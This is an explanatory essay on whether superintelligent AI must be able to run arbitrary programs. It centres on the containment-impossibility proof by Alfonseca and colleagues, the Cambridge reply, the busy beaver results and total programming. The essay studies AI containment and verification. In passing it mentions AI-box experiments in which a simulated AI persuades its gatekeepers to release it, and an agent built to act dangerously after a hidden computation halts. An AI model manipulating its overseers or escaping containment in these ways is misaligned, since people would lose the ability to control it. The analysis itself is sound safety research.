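# Whether AI that surpasses human ability must be able to run arbitrary programs

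## The question and the concepts it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the most gifted people. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether such a system must be able to run any computer program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (January 2021) that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent machine will stay contained, because no procedure can work out, for every program, whether running it would harm people. Their argument assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program. A month later, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) rejected that assumption in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They wrote that even an AI better than people at every task people routinely face need not, in principle, be a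 system that "executes arbitrary subroutines". They argued for this claim but did not demonstrate it. The claim has several possible meanings, and some are much easier to accept than others.

### Programs and the machines that run them

A program is a list of instructions exact enough to follow without judgement. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the idea by describing a human computer, a clerk whose job was to work through calculations by following fixed rules from a book, with as much paper as the work needed. In a machine, a table of instructions held in memory replaces the book. One of Turing's examples is the instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302, which a machine might store as the digits 6809430217. Another is a conditional jump, which sends the machine to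 the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise lets it carry on to the next instruction. Jumps let a machine repeat the same few instructions until some condition holds, so a very short program can run for a very long time, or for ever if the condition never holds.

A subroutine is a program that a larger program calls to do part of its work. A payroll program, for instance, might call a tax routine once for each employee. The programmer picked that routine in advance and knows what it does. An interpreter is a program that takes another program as its input and carries out its instructions one by one. The Python interpreter prints 5 when given `print(2 + 3)` and plays chess when given the text of a chess program. A system that can execute arbitrary subroutines must be able to run ones its programmers did not pick in advance, so it has to contain something that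 works as an interpreter.

Mathematicians prove things about all programs using the Turing machine, a model much simpler than any real computer. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table lists, for each state and each symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a small machine that adds two numbers. It represents a number *n* as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so the sum 3 + 4 starts as four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right until it meets the 0, changes it to a 1, then returns to the left end and erases one more 1. The eight 1s that remain represent 7.

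That machine can only add. A universal machine has a table that lets it read from its tape a description of any other Turing machine, followed by that machine's input, and produce whatever that machine would have produced. It is an interpreter with no limit on time or memory. As Turing noted, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each job, since one suitably programmed machine can do them all. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step method can. "Any program" therefore means the same thing whichever programming language is used. Universality is surprisingly easy to achieve. Nearly every general-purpose programming language has it, and so do the typesetting system TeX and the card game Magic: The Gathering.

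### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question whether a given program stops on a given input. No procedure answers it correctly for all programs. Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist, gave a very short version of the proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal* in 1965. Suppose that someone has written a tester T, a program that takes the text of any program and always returns the right verdict, "stops" or "does not stop". Anyone who has T can write a second program, P:

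```
program P:
    if T(P) returns "stops":   loop for ever
    otherwise:                 stop
```

P runs the tester T on P's own text, which programmers can arrange. If T returns "stops", P loops forever, and if T returns "does not stop", P stops. T is wrong about P either way, so no tester can be right about every program.

Strachey concluded that the function T cannot exist, which is slightly wrong. T does exist, as H. G. ApSimon objected in the same journal that year and egdaylight points out in a blog post about the letter. Every program either stops or doesn't, so there is a correct verdict for each one, but no program can compute all those verdicts.

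The theorem also leaves many individual programs easy to judge. For example, a program that only prints one word will stop, while a program whose only instruction is to repeat that instruction will run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues explain in their glossary that the theorem rules out predicting all programs, but not predicting some of them.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time, however long that is. A decidable question can therefore be impractical to answer. For example, whether a whole number has a divisor other than 1 and itself is decidable because one can try every candidate, but trying them all for a thousand-digit number would take longer than the sun will last. Faster methods exist for this question, but for many decidable questions nobody knows one. An undecidable question, in turn, can sometimes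 be answered in the cases people care about. Whether a program halts is undecidable in general, yet engineers have software that automatically proves that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish.

### What "executes arbitrary subroutines" can mean

The phrase "able to run arbitrary programs" can describe at least three properties. A system is universal in principle if somebody could make it run any program, even if it never does. It is equipped to run code if it has an interpreter and runs programs that it writes or receives. It runs programs without selection if it executes any program it encounters, whether or not the program stops or serves the task. Three ordinary cases show that a system can have some of these properties without the others.

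A basic pocket calculator has none of the three. It multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, using a program the manufacturer fixed. But the user can't enter a new list of instructions or make the machine jump on a condition, so no sequence of key presses will make it play chess.

A laptop is universal in principle, if one ignores the size of its memory. It is also equipped to run code as sold, since any web browser contains an interpreter. Its processor does not select which programs to run, and will execute an endless loop as readily as a spreadsheet. The owner makes any selection, or an employer does by locking the laptop to a list of approved programs. Locking the laptop leaves its processor exactly as universal as before, though it might then run only twenty programs.

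Turing remarked in 1948 that a person with pencil, paper and an eraser, working under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". Both Alfonseca and colleagues and CSER quote the remark. A patient enough person with a rule book and enough paper could work through any program by hand, though hardly anyone does. Someone who has never seen code is universal in principle but not equipped to run it. A programmer who traces ten lines on paper to find a bug is equipped, but she picked those lines for a reason, so she isn't running programs without selection.

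The two sides have been arguing about slightly different properties. Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one whose program can simulate a universal Turing machine. The machine must be universal in principle, but it never has to use the ability. Taken literally, CSER's sentence about arbitrary subroutines means that superhuman AI could lack even that ability. But CSER's researchers go on to write that the routines such a system executes will surely be ones that are likely to end and that help with its problems, which is an argument against running programs without selection. This weaker claim is easy to grant, because a machine that executed programs at random would have no obvious use. It is also compatible with the assumption in the 2021 paper, since a machine can be selective about what it runs and still be able to run any program. The contested claim is the literal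 one, that AI could surpass people without being universal in principle.

### Better than people at what

"Surpasses human ability" needs the same treatment. The lowest standard is being better than people at one task. Machines met this standard long ago. Alfonseca and colleagues list chess, checkers, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and certain kinds of poker as examples. A machine can meet it without being able to run arbitrary programs, as a pocket calculator does for multiplication.

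The other extreme is a system better than people at every task that anyone could pose. By definition, such a system can run every program, because "carry out this program and report the result" is a task. But no machine could fully meet this standard, because "state, for any program, whether it stops" is also a task.

CSER's standard, all the tasks that people routinely face, lies between these two, but its edge is vague because CSER's researchers don't list the tasks they mean. It presumably includes driving, diagnosing an illness and drafting a contract. It may also include tracing and running unfamiliar code, which programmers do every working day, and then it might require the very ability that the researchers say a superhuman system can do without. Alfonseca and colleagues take their standard from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of an entity "smarter than the best human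 brains in practically every field". That is more demanding than CSER's wording, since it covers work that very few people ever do, and Alfonseca and colleagues want such machines to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change. It still doesn't cover every conceivable task. The two groups may therefore disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. The question is open only for CSER's and Bostrom's standards, because the other two settle it in opposite directions.

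### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, no physical computer is universal, because a universal machine has unlimited memory and every physical computer has a finite amount. This did not trouble Turing, since a machine uses only a finite part of its memory at any one time, and one can imagine adding more as needed.

The halting problem is decidable, however, for a machine with a fixed amount of memory, no random element and no further input from outside. Such a machine has a limited number of possible configurations, so it must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat the same cycle forever. To decide whether it halts, one can count the configurations and run the machine for more steps than that. If it is still running, it will never stop. Taken literally, then, the halting theorem doesn't cover any computer that anyone has built.

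The wait would be impractically long. Turing put the number of states of the Manchester computer of 1950 at about $2^{165{,}000}$, which has about fifty thousand digits. No increase in speed would make it feasible to run through that many steps. That machine had about twenty kilobytes of memory, and a modern laptop has hundreds of thousands of times more.

So computer scientists keep the idealisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the unlimited tape and time are also there so that no function counts as uncomputable merely for lack of memory. Some functions that a Turing machine can compute would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The idealisation also makes negative results strong, because if even a Turing machine cannot compute a function, no computer that people could build will. A plainer reason is that the text of a program seldom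 depends on the size of the memory. The same Python script runs on a laptop and on a large server, and somebody who wants to understand the script asks what it would do given enough memory.

"Universal" fairly describes a laptop in this idealised sense, and the rest of the discussion uses the word that way. The term becomes misleading when someone treats a theorem about unlimited machines as proof that a particular device with limits cannot be analysed.

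### Why the answer matters

The halting theorem is about all programs, as is the theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which extends it to practically every question about what a program will do, including whether it will do harm. These theorems apply to an AI system to the extent that it could be made to behave like any program. If AI that surpasses people has to be universal in principle, then no single checking procedure can give the right answer for everything the AI might run. Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a particular program has a stated property, cannot help with superintelligence because it works only for highly restricted classes of programs. If superhuman AI doesn't have to be universal, engineers could try to build it inside such a restricted class, where the theorems don't rule out a general check.

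The answer could also affect research funding and careers. CSER's researchers wrote their reply because press coverage had presented the paper as proof that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. They feared that readers who believed this would have reason to withdraw resources from verification and AI safety research. But they acknowledged that a program may be too complex for anyone to predict in practice, even where computability theory doesn't rule out predicting it, and they called this a great potential source of risk.

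## How the containment proof uses the assumption

The proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* is about a page long, and only its last step concerns superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues published it in a 2016 preprint and repeated it almost word for word in the 2021 article. They made the abstract slightly more cautious by changing "such containment" to "total containment" in the claim about what is impossible in principle.

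### The proof step by step

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that takes the state of the world as its input, D, and acts on the world according to its output. To keep the machine from hurting anyone, engineers would need two more programs. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE, and allows it otherwise. Control is trivial to write for anyone who has Harm, so the remaining problem is whether Harm can be written.

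A Control program that blocked every run would protect everyone but fail the definition, which also requires it to allow harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues make the engineers' job easier by assuming that somebody has already written down exactly what counts as harm. Their result therefore doesn't depend on the vagueness of the word "harm".

They then write a program called HaltHarm:

```
program HaltHarm(T, I):
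    run T on I
    perform HarmHumans()
```

Here T is any Turing machine, I is its input, and HarmHumans() is a harmful act that takes finite time, such as opening the gates of a dam above a town. Running T hurts nobody, because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. HaltHarm reaches its second line, HarmHumans(), only if T halts on I, so it harms people exactly when T halts on I.

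Suppose a Harm program always returns the right answer. Anyone could then find out whether T stops on I by calling Harm on HaltHarm, with T and I as the input, without running HaltHarm. TRUE would mean that T stops and FALSE that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so nobody can write such a Harm program. The harming problem is therefore undecidable, which is Theorem 1 of the paper.

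Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits Alfonseca and colleagues with the step from halting to harm and gives a concrete case. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Let T test the even numbers one after another and stop if it finds an exception. HaltHarm then does harm only if the conjecture is false, so a correct Harm program would have to settle the conjecture. Pérez-Acle tested a program of this kind for up to a million steps and saw nothing forbidden, but that is no evidence about what it does later. Seeing a program break a rule proves that it is unsafe, but no procedure can eventually confirm every safe program as safe.

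In their 2021 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues write that any Harm program would have to simulate R, and their abstract gives the impossibility of such a simulation as the reason containment fails. But a checker can sometimes clear a program by reading it, for example when the program contains no instruction that affects anything outside the computer's memory. Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the claim about simulation, because it rules out every method of computing Harm, whether or not the method involves running R.

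### From all programs to one machine

Theorem 1 concerns the set of all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence in particular through Assumption 2, which has two parts. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, with D ranging over all the inputs that such a machine can take. The language of R must also contain at least one operation like HarmHumans(). A superintelligent machine can then do whatever any Turing machine can do, and it can cause harm. From this they conclude, in Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

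The paper gives several reasons for the assumption, including that both R and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex". But complexity doesn't make a program universal. A table listing the product of every pair of whole numbers up to a billion would be enormous, but it could only be used for multiplication.

Alfonseca and colleagues give their main reason for the assumption when they dismiss formal verification, which engineers have used on restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They expect superintelligent machines to be written in Turing-complete languages, to have powerful sensors and to take the state of the world as input. They think this is unavoidable if the machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, problems that in their view "forbid the limitations" of verification.

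This argument confuses a language with a program written in it. Python is Turing-complete, but many Python programs are easy to predict. The paper also doesn't name any part of the work on epidemics that a restricted program could not do. A simulation that steps through 365 days of an outbreak and then ends is guaranteed to stop, however many people it tracks. The problems the paper lists are hard, but their difficulty doesn't show that solving them takes a universal machine.

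Alfonseca and colleagues also limit what follows from the corollary. Programmers deal with other incomputable problems by accepting approximate answers, and the best they could hope for here is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. Read this way, the corollary rules out a perfect guarantee but leaves open how close to one they can get.

### Rice's theorem and how a machine computes

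CSER's researchers trace the core of the argument to Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The standard proof of Rice's theorem has the same structure as the proof about harm. Suppose a procedure could recognise every program that squares its input. Given any program T and input I, one could write a program that runs T on I, discards the result and then squares the number the user entered. That program squares its input if T stops on I and never produces anything if T doesn't, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. Replacing the squaring with a harmful act gives HaltHarm. The idea is therefore old, as CSER's researchers point out. But Alfonseca and colleagues prove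 Theorem 1 directly from the halting problem, not from Rice's theorem. They use Rice's theorem afterwards, to argue that no procedure could recognise every superintelligent machine either.

In that later passage they state Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered any property that some Turing machines have and others lack. Having exactly five states is such a property, but anyone can check it by counting. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, built an objection on this gap. He calls a trait semantic if it depends only on what a machine computes, and syntactic if two machines that compute the same thing can differ in it. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. Speed is syntactic, since a programmer can slow down any program with pointless loops without changing its answers.

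Fox suspects that containment is syntactic. He defines a contained machine as one that leaks no dangerous information, either in its output or while it runs. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then run exactly like a harmless machine. The two machines would give the same outputs, but an observer who could see the tape would learn the secret from only one of them. If containment depends on how a machine runs as well as on what it outputs, Rice's theorem doesn't show that containment is undecidable. Fox makes the same point about intelligence, since people might have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, however good the answers were.

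The objection is weaker than it may seem, because a syntactic trait can also be undecidable, as Fox himself shows. One example is the trait of having an even number of lines and stopping on every input, which is syntactic because it depends on how the program's text is laid out. Adding a blank line to a program with an odd number of lines makes the number even without changing what the program does. A procedure that could decide this trait could therefore also decide whether any program stops on every input, which no procedure can do. Fox expects containment to be undecidable too, but his evidence is weak because it concerns how persuadable people are rather than what a procedure can decide. He cites role-playing experiments in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI, persuaded human gatekeepers to let him out in three of five attempts.

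More importantly, Theorem 1 still holds, because its proof doesn't use Rice's theorem. It matters only whether HaltHarm opens the dam, not how it computes along the way. The direct argument may also work for Fox's definition. One could write a program that simulates T on I in a code that reveals nothing, and then publishes a secret. Unless storing the secret counts as a leak, that program is contained only if T never stops.

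### The reply from Cambridge

CSER's researchers made four separate arguments in their reply of February 2021, and only one of them contradicts Assumption 2 outright.

The researchers first point out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for judging arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, for example, is perfectly predictable. They compare this with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. They add that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

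CSER recognises that this doesn't refute the paper, because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER answers that engineers could build the AI so that it doesn't. This answer takes the claim about subroutines literally and contradicts Assumption 2.

The reason they give for believing it is that the problems people face and care about are not arbitrary. If so, a system could get by with routines suited to those problems, though only a close look at what the tasks demand could establish this.

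They also doubt that anyone would call a machine superintelligent if it systematically ran arbitrary programs, since a capable machine would choose which programs to run. Here they cite Turing's remark that a person with pencil and paper is in effect a universal machine.

Alfonseca and colleagues quote the same remark straight after Assumption 2 to support the idea that a superintelligent machine can do everything a Turing machine can. They imply that if a clerk with a pencil is universal, a machine that far outdoes the clerk must be universal too. CSER's researchers reply that people choose what to work on for reasons, and that we would hardly call them "unpredictable in principle".

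Both uses of the remark are fair. Suppose an employer gives a clerk a rule book and tells him to press a button when he finishes the calculation. If he works through every book he receives, he does by hand what HaltHarm does, and no procedure can predict for every book whether he will press the button. If he accepts only books whose calculations he knows to be short, anyone can predict that he will press it, although he is as capable of following rules as before. Requiring a good reason to run a program is a weaker safeguard. Mathematicians have good reasons to search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, but nobody knows whether the search would end.

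CSER's researchers don't describe a design for a superhuman system that cannot run arbitrary programs, and they report no experiments, but Assumption 2 is no better supported.

### The fifth busy beaver

The claim that people can settle particular cases has had an unusually clear test since 2021, on a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues had used to illustrate how hard containment would be.

Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game in 1962. It covers every Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols that eventually stops when started on a blank tape of zeros. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes, and Σ(*n*) is the largest number of 1s that any of them leaves on the tape. No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*, because it would then solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. It could run any two-symbol machine with *n* states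 for S(*n*) steps, and a machine still running after that would never stop.

When the 2021 paper appeared, mathematicians knew these values only up to four states. The best known five-state machine left 4,098 ones after 47,176,870 steps. About forty others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine, with vastly more states, would be even harder to judge.

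Specialists had been pessimistic too. In 1963 Radó called the four-state Busy Beaver case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state values. An online collaboration, most of whose members have no academic post, completed a proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that S(5) is 47,176,870 and Σ(5) is 4,098.

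There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines. The collaboration cut this to 181,385,789 by treating machines as the same if they differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach. Its members then wrote programs that could each decide whether the machines in a large family halt. Nearly all of these programs look for a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and is never left once the machine is inside it. If such a set exists, the machine can never halt. None of the programs could decide thirteen of the machines, so the members had to write a separate proof for each. One of the thirteen enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof-checking software Coq verified the complete argument.

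A problem with no general solution can have very many solvable cases. Blanchard and colleagues point out that they had no universal decider and could not have had one, yet they settled every machine on their list. Their success also weakens the inference from tiny machines to superintelligent ones. Busy beaver researchers have to deal with every machine of a given size, including those hardest to analyze. Engineers can choose which program to write, and even a large program may be easy to reason about if they design it to be.

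The six-state case is less encouraging, with about 1,214 machines out of roughly 33 billion still open. One of them, which the collaboration calls Antihydra, depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down if the result is not whole. Antihydra runs forever if the odd numbers in this sequence never outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. They almost certainly never do, but a proof looks very hard, and Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

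Antihydra also counts against CSER's remark about deliberate effort, because nobody designed it; it turned up in a list of all the six-state machines. Such machines are rare, however, with only about one in 27 million still open. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and likewise concluded that the obstacle is typical of programs built to defeat a checker, not of programs in general. Neither collection much resembles the software in an AI system, so this is only weak evidence that engineers would seldom run into the problem.

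### One program, every input

Every machine in the busy beaver game starts on the same blank tape, so each answer concerns one program with one input. An AI system has to deal with inputs that its makers cannot list in advance. A guarantee about it would have to cover all of them, so pointing to particular programs is much less help.

HaltHarm is a single program whose two lines of text never change, while T and I arrive as input. Theorem 1 therefore already applies to a fixed program, because no procedure can decide, for every input, whether HaltHarm will do harm. Settling on one program and studying it closely lets engineers escape this result if they choose the program that ignores its input and prints "I am not dangerous", but not if they choose a universal program that goes on to do something harmful whenever the program it has been running stops. This is easy to miss in CSER's retelling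 of the proof, where the sample code has the unknown program written into it, so each new halting question produces a different program to judge.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a version of this for a simple model of current AI agents, in which a fixed language model sends programs to a computer and gets back the results. Their agent always has the computer run a universal program on the user's input, waits for the result, and then has the computer run a dangerous program. The agent is therefore dangerous on exactly those inputs for which the universal program stops, and no algorithm can determine for every input whether it will stop. The result shows that an inspector can know everything about how an agent works and still have no general method for telling which inputs are dangerous. It is not evidence that ordinary agents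 are unpredictable, because this agent was designed only for the proof.

Capping the length of the input only partly helps. There are finitely many inputs shorter than, say, a thousand characters, so a finite table with the right answer for each of them exists. But Franco and Gershenson show that no algorithm can produce the correct table for every cap. The same is true of the busy beaver values. Each S(*n*) is a definite number, and mathematicians have found five of them, but no algorithm can compute them all. No one knows yet whether any five-state machine is universal. If one is, mathematicians know what it does on a blank tape, but no algorithm can determine for every starting tape whether it stops.

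The appeal to particular programs therefore cannot replace CSER's claim about subroutines. If R is universal and its harmful acts depend on what it runs, knowing R's text is not enough to tell whether it will do harm. But if R always stopped, a checker could in principle simulate it on any given input and see whether it did harm, however long that took.

### An interpreter that can do no harm

Even a universal program can be provably harmless, however. Here is one that differs from HaltHarm only in its second line:

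```
program Lamp(T, I):
    run T on I, in memory only
    switch on a green lamp
```

Lamp contains a universal interpreter, so it can run any program T on any input I and keep the result in its memory. No program can predict, for every input, whether the lamp will come on. Harm is still easy to compute for Lamp, because all it can do to the outside world is switch on a light. A checker could return FALSE for every input without looking at T and always be right. If the switch were connected to the gates of the dam, harm would become undecidable. The interpreter is the same in both cases, so universality alone does not make harm undecidable. The outcome of the interpreted program must also determine whether a harmful operation takes place.

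Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this kind of isolation when they say that running T can't hurt anybody. But Assumption 2, read literally, requires only that R can simulate a universal machine and that R's language contains a harmful operation. Lamp meets both requirements if it is written in a language that has a command for opening dams, even if it never uses the command. The assumption doesn't require that the programs R simulates can perform the harmful operation. A more generous reading, which assumes more than universality, is that R accepts programs in its own language and carries out their harmful commands for real. HaltHarm is then among the programs that R can run, and Corollary 3 follows.

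The extra assumption is plausible for many useful machines. Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that acts on the world as a function of its output, whereas Lamp does almost nothing. Fox, following the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that a completely sealed machine cannot help with any real-world problem. Lamp would be more useful if it displayed T's result on a screen, but that result might be a recipe for a nerve agent, which someone might follow.

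There are options between sealing a machine off and leaving it unrestricted. Suppose a railway lets an interpreter run any program in search of a better timetable. A short, fixed routine then rejects any timetable that puts two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time, and the railway keeps its old timetable until a new one passes. Nobody can predict in general whether the search will end or what it will produce. But every timetable that passes is free of such conflicts, because the routine only has to check a finite list of times and places. A verified operating system, which CSER's researchers cite as a success of formal verification, is similar. It is built to run programs its makers have never seen, and the proof covers only the operating system itself.

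This approach works only when someone can state the harm as a checkable fact about the output, which is straightforward for trains on a track. Nobody knows how to write the routine for a new vaccine or a plan to reduce poverty, the kinds of problem for which Alfonseca and colleagues expect people to want a superintelligent machine.

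## What programs that always stop can compute

One way around the containment proof is to build an AI system entirely from total programs, which stop on every input. How much ability this would sacrifice depends on what total programs can compute. They can compute nearly everything that anyone would wait for a computer to finish, and can even run programs their makers have never seen.

### Loops with a fixed number of repetitions

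In 1967 Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described a language without the jumps that allow a program to run forever. Its programs work on registers, which are named stores that each hold a whole number of any size. Three instructions change a register: `X = 0`, `X = Y` and `X = X + 1`. The other two, `LOOP X` and `END`, mark the start and end of a block that the machine repeats X times. The machine reads X once, before the first repetition, and later changes to X make no difference to the count. So this program doubles X and stops, although it raises X on every round:

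```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

Multiplication takes one loop inside another:

```
Z = 0
LOOP X
    LOOP Y
        Z = Z + 1
    END
END
```

If X is 3 and Y is 4, the inner loop adds 1 to Z four times, the outer loop repeats this three times, and Z ends at 12.

The language has no instruction for subtraction, but a loop can also subtract 1 from a register X. The program sets a spare register A to 0, then repeats two instructions X times: copy A into X, and add 1 to A. If X starts at 4, the loop sets it to 0, 1, 2 and then 3, which is one less than its starting value.

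Every LOOP program stops. A program without loops runs each instruction once and then stops. A loop takes a block that stops and repeats it a fixed number of times, so the loop also stops, even if the block contains other loops.

Long before 1967, logicians knew the functions that LOOP programs compute as the primitive recursive functions. A definition by primitive recursion gives a function's value at 0 and a rule for getting each later value from the one before. For example, 0! is 1 and (*n* + 1)! is (*n* + 1) × *n*!, so working out 5! takes five applications of the rule. Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly these functions. The primitive recursive functions include powers, the *n*th prime number and, according to the encyclopedia article *Primitive recursive*, most of the computable functions that number theorists study.

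### A function that outgrows every LOOP program

Meyer and Ritchie also worked out how long a LOOP program can run, using a series of functions that each grow faster than the last. The first, *f*₁, doubles a number. For positive *x*, each later function *f*ₙ₊₁(*x*) starts from 1 and applies *f*ₙ *x* times. So *f*₂(*x*) is 2ˣ, and *f*₃(*x*) is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. At *x* = 3, the first four functions give 6, 8, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth gives a tower of 65,536 twos. If a program has *k* instructions and nests its loops at most *n* deep, its running time is at most the result of applying *f*ₙ *k* times to its largest input.

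Let F be the function that takes *n* and *x* as inputs and returns *f*ₙ(*x*). Wilhelm Ackermann published a version of it in the 1920s. Calude, Marcus and Tevy recount that Gabriel Sudan, who was in Germany with the mathematician David Hilbert in the same years as Ackermann, found a similar function. Anyone can compute F by following its definition, and the calculation always ends. But no LOOP program computes it, because the programmer has to fix the depth of the loops in advance and F needs deeper loops for larger *n*. Suppose a LOOP program did compute F, with *k* instructions and loops nested *d* deep. When computing *f*_{d+1}(*x*), the number of steps it could take would be bounded by *f*_d applied *k* times. For large enough *x* the answer is bigger than that bound, so a program that can only count upwards by ones would stop before reaching it.

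The loss has no practical effect. A function is primitive recursive if some program computes it within a time limit that is itself primitive recursive, and any calculation that a real computer could finish fits easily within such a limit. For an input of 5, a limit of *f*₃ steps already allows 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, a number with nearly twenty thousand digits.

The guarantee of stopping is correspondingly weak. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program that needed *f*₇ steps "might just as well contain an infinite loop", since it would outlast the Milky Way on any input above 2.

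### Total languages for working programmers

Large programs are awkward to write in LOOP. The computer scientist David Turner proposed a more convenient language in which every program still stops in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995), and he developed the idea in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). One of his aims was to make programs obey ordinary mathematics. Seo's *Total functional programming* (2015) illustrates how they can fail to do so with a function defined by loop(*n*) = 1 + loop(*n*). Most languages allow this definition, but subtracting loop(*n*) from both sides gives 0 = 1. The algebra fails because loop(*n*) never produces a number.

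Turner's main rule is that a function may call itself only on a part of the input it received. A function that adds up a list, for instance, can add the first item to the sum of the remaining items, because the list gets shorter with each call and eventually runs out. Every basic operation must also give some answer, so 0 divided by 0 is 0. The compiler checks the rule about calls from the program's text and rejects programs that break it. (Linux does something comparable with eBPF, a facility for loading small programs into the core of the operating system.)

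These rules allow more than LOOP does because functions in Turner's language can take other functions as inputs, which is enough to define Ackermann's function. Turner (2006), in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*, cites Kurt Gödel's 1958 result that a simple language of this type can express every function on whole numbers that mathematicians can prove to be total from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

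Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already follow his rule, and he conjectured that programmers could rewrite the rest without making them slower. For example, quicksort, a standard sorting method, breaks the rule, but treesort follows it and makes the same comparisons. For harder cases, programmers can use what Turner called a sledgehammer. They give the function an extra input, a number at least as large as the number of steps it will need, and the function counts down from it as it runs.

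### An interpreter with a step budget

The same countdown works for programs that nobody has seen yet. Let BoundedRun be an interpreter that takes any program P, an input I and a step budget *n*:

```
program BoundedRun(P, I, n):
    prepare to run P on I
    LOOP n
        if P has not stopped: carry out its next step
    END
    if P has stopped: return its result
    otherwise:        return "out of time"
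```

P can be any program in any language, including one that never stops. BoundedRun always stops, because it runs its loop *n* times and then returns a result.

Take a program that adds up the numbers from X down to 1, with S starting at 0:

```
1: if X = 0, stop and return S
2: add X to S
3: subtract 1 from X
4: go to line 1
```

If X is 4, the program makes four rounds of four steps, then one last check, and returns 10 after 17 steps. With a budget of 1,000, BoundedRun reaches that result at step 17, does nothing for its remaining 983 rounds and returns 10. With a budget of 10, it returns "out of time". If a typing error turned line 3 into "add 1 to X", X would never reach 0, and BoundedRun would return "out of time" for every budget. With a budget of 10, it would give the same answer for the working program and the broken one. BoundedRun doesn't solve the halting problem, because "out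 of time" never shows that a program would have run forever.

BoundedRun can be written even in LOOP. matklad (2024), in *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, describes a Turing machine as a finite-state machine with two stacks, which hold the tape on either side of the head. Moving the head moves a symbol from one stack to the other. If the symbols are 0 and 1, each stack can be represented by a whole number in binary. Adding a symbol means doubling the number and perhaps adding 1, while removing one means halving it and rounding down. LOOP can do all of this, so a fixed LOOP routine can carry out one step of any Turing machine, and an outer loop can repeat the routine *n* times. Meyer and Ritchie used a similar construction in one of their proofs. They put all of a program's instructions inside a single loop, with flags to mark which one came next, and the loop reproduced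 the whole run if its count was high enough.

A step budget can be so large that no user would ever reach it. A processor that carries out a billion steps a second needs about 32 years to use up 10¹⁸ steps. With that budget, BoundedRun would give the same result as a universal machine for every program that finishes within that time, ignoring the overhead of interpretation. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in the 1930s that a universal machine needs only one unbounded search in addition to primitive recursive parts. Here, that search means trying larger and larger values of *n* until a result appears.

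### Two forms of the Cambridge claim

A system can therefore give up universality and still run arbitrary programs. CSER's claim that superhuman AI need not execute "arbitrary subroutines" could mean that such AI can do without unbounded execution (the weak form) or that it can do without any general interpreter, even one with a step budget (the strong form).

The weak form is very hard to deny. Suppose that a universal machine could surpass people at every task they routinely face. Engineers could give each run a time limit longer than anyone would wait, and the machine would still give the same answers on every task it could finish within that limit. So if a universal machine could be superhuman, a bounded one could be too.

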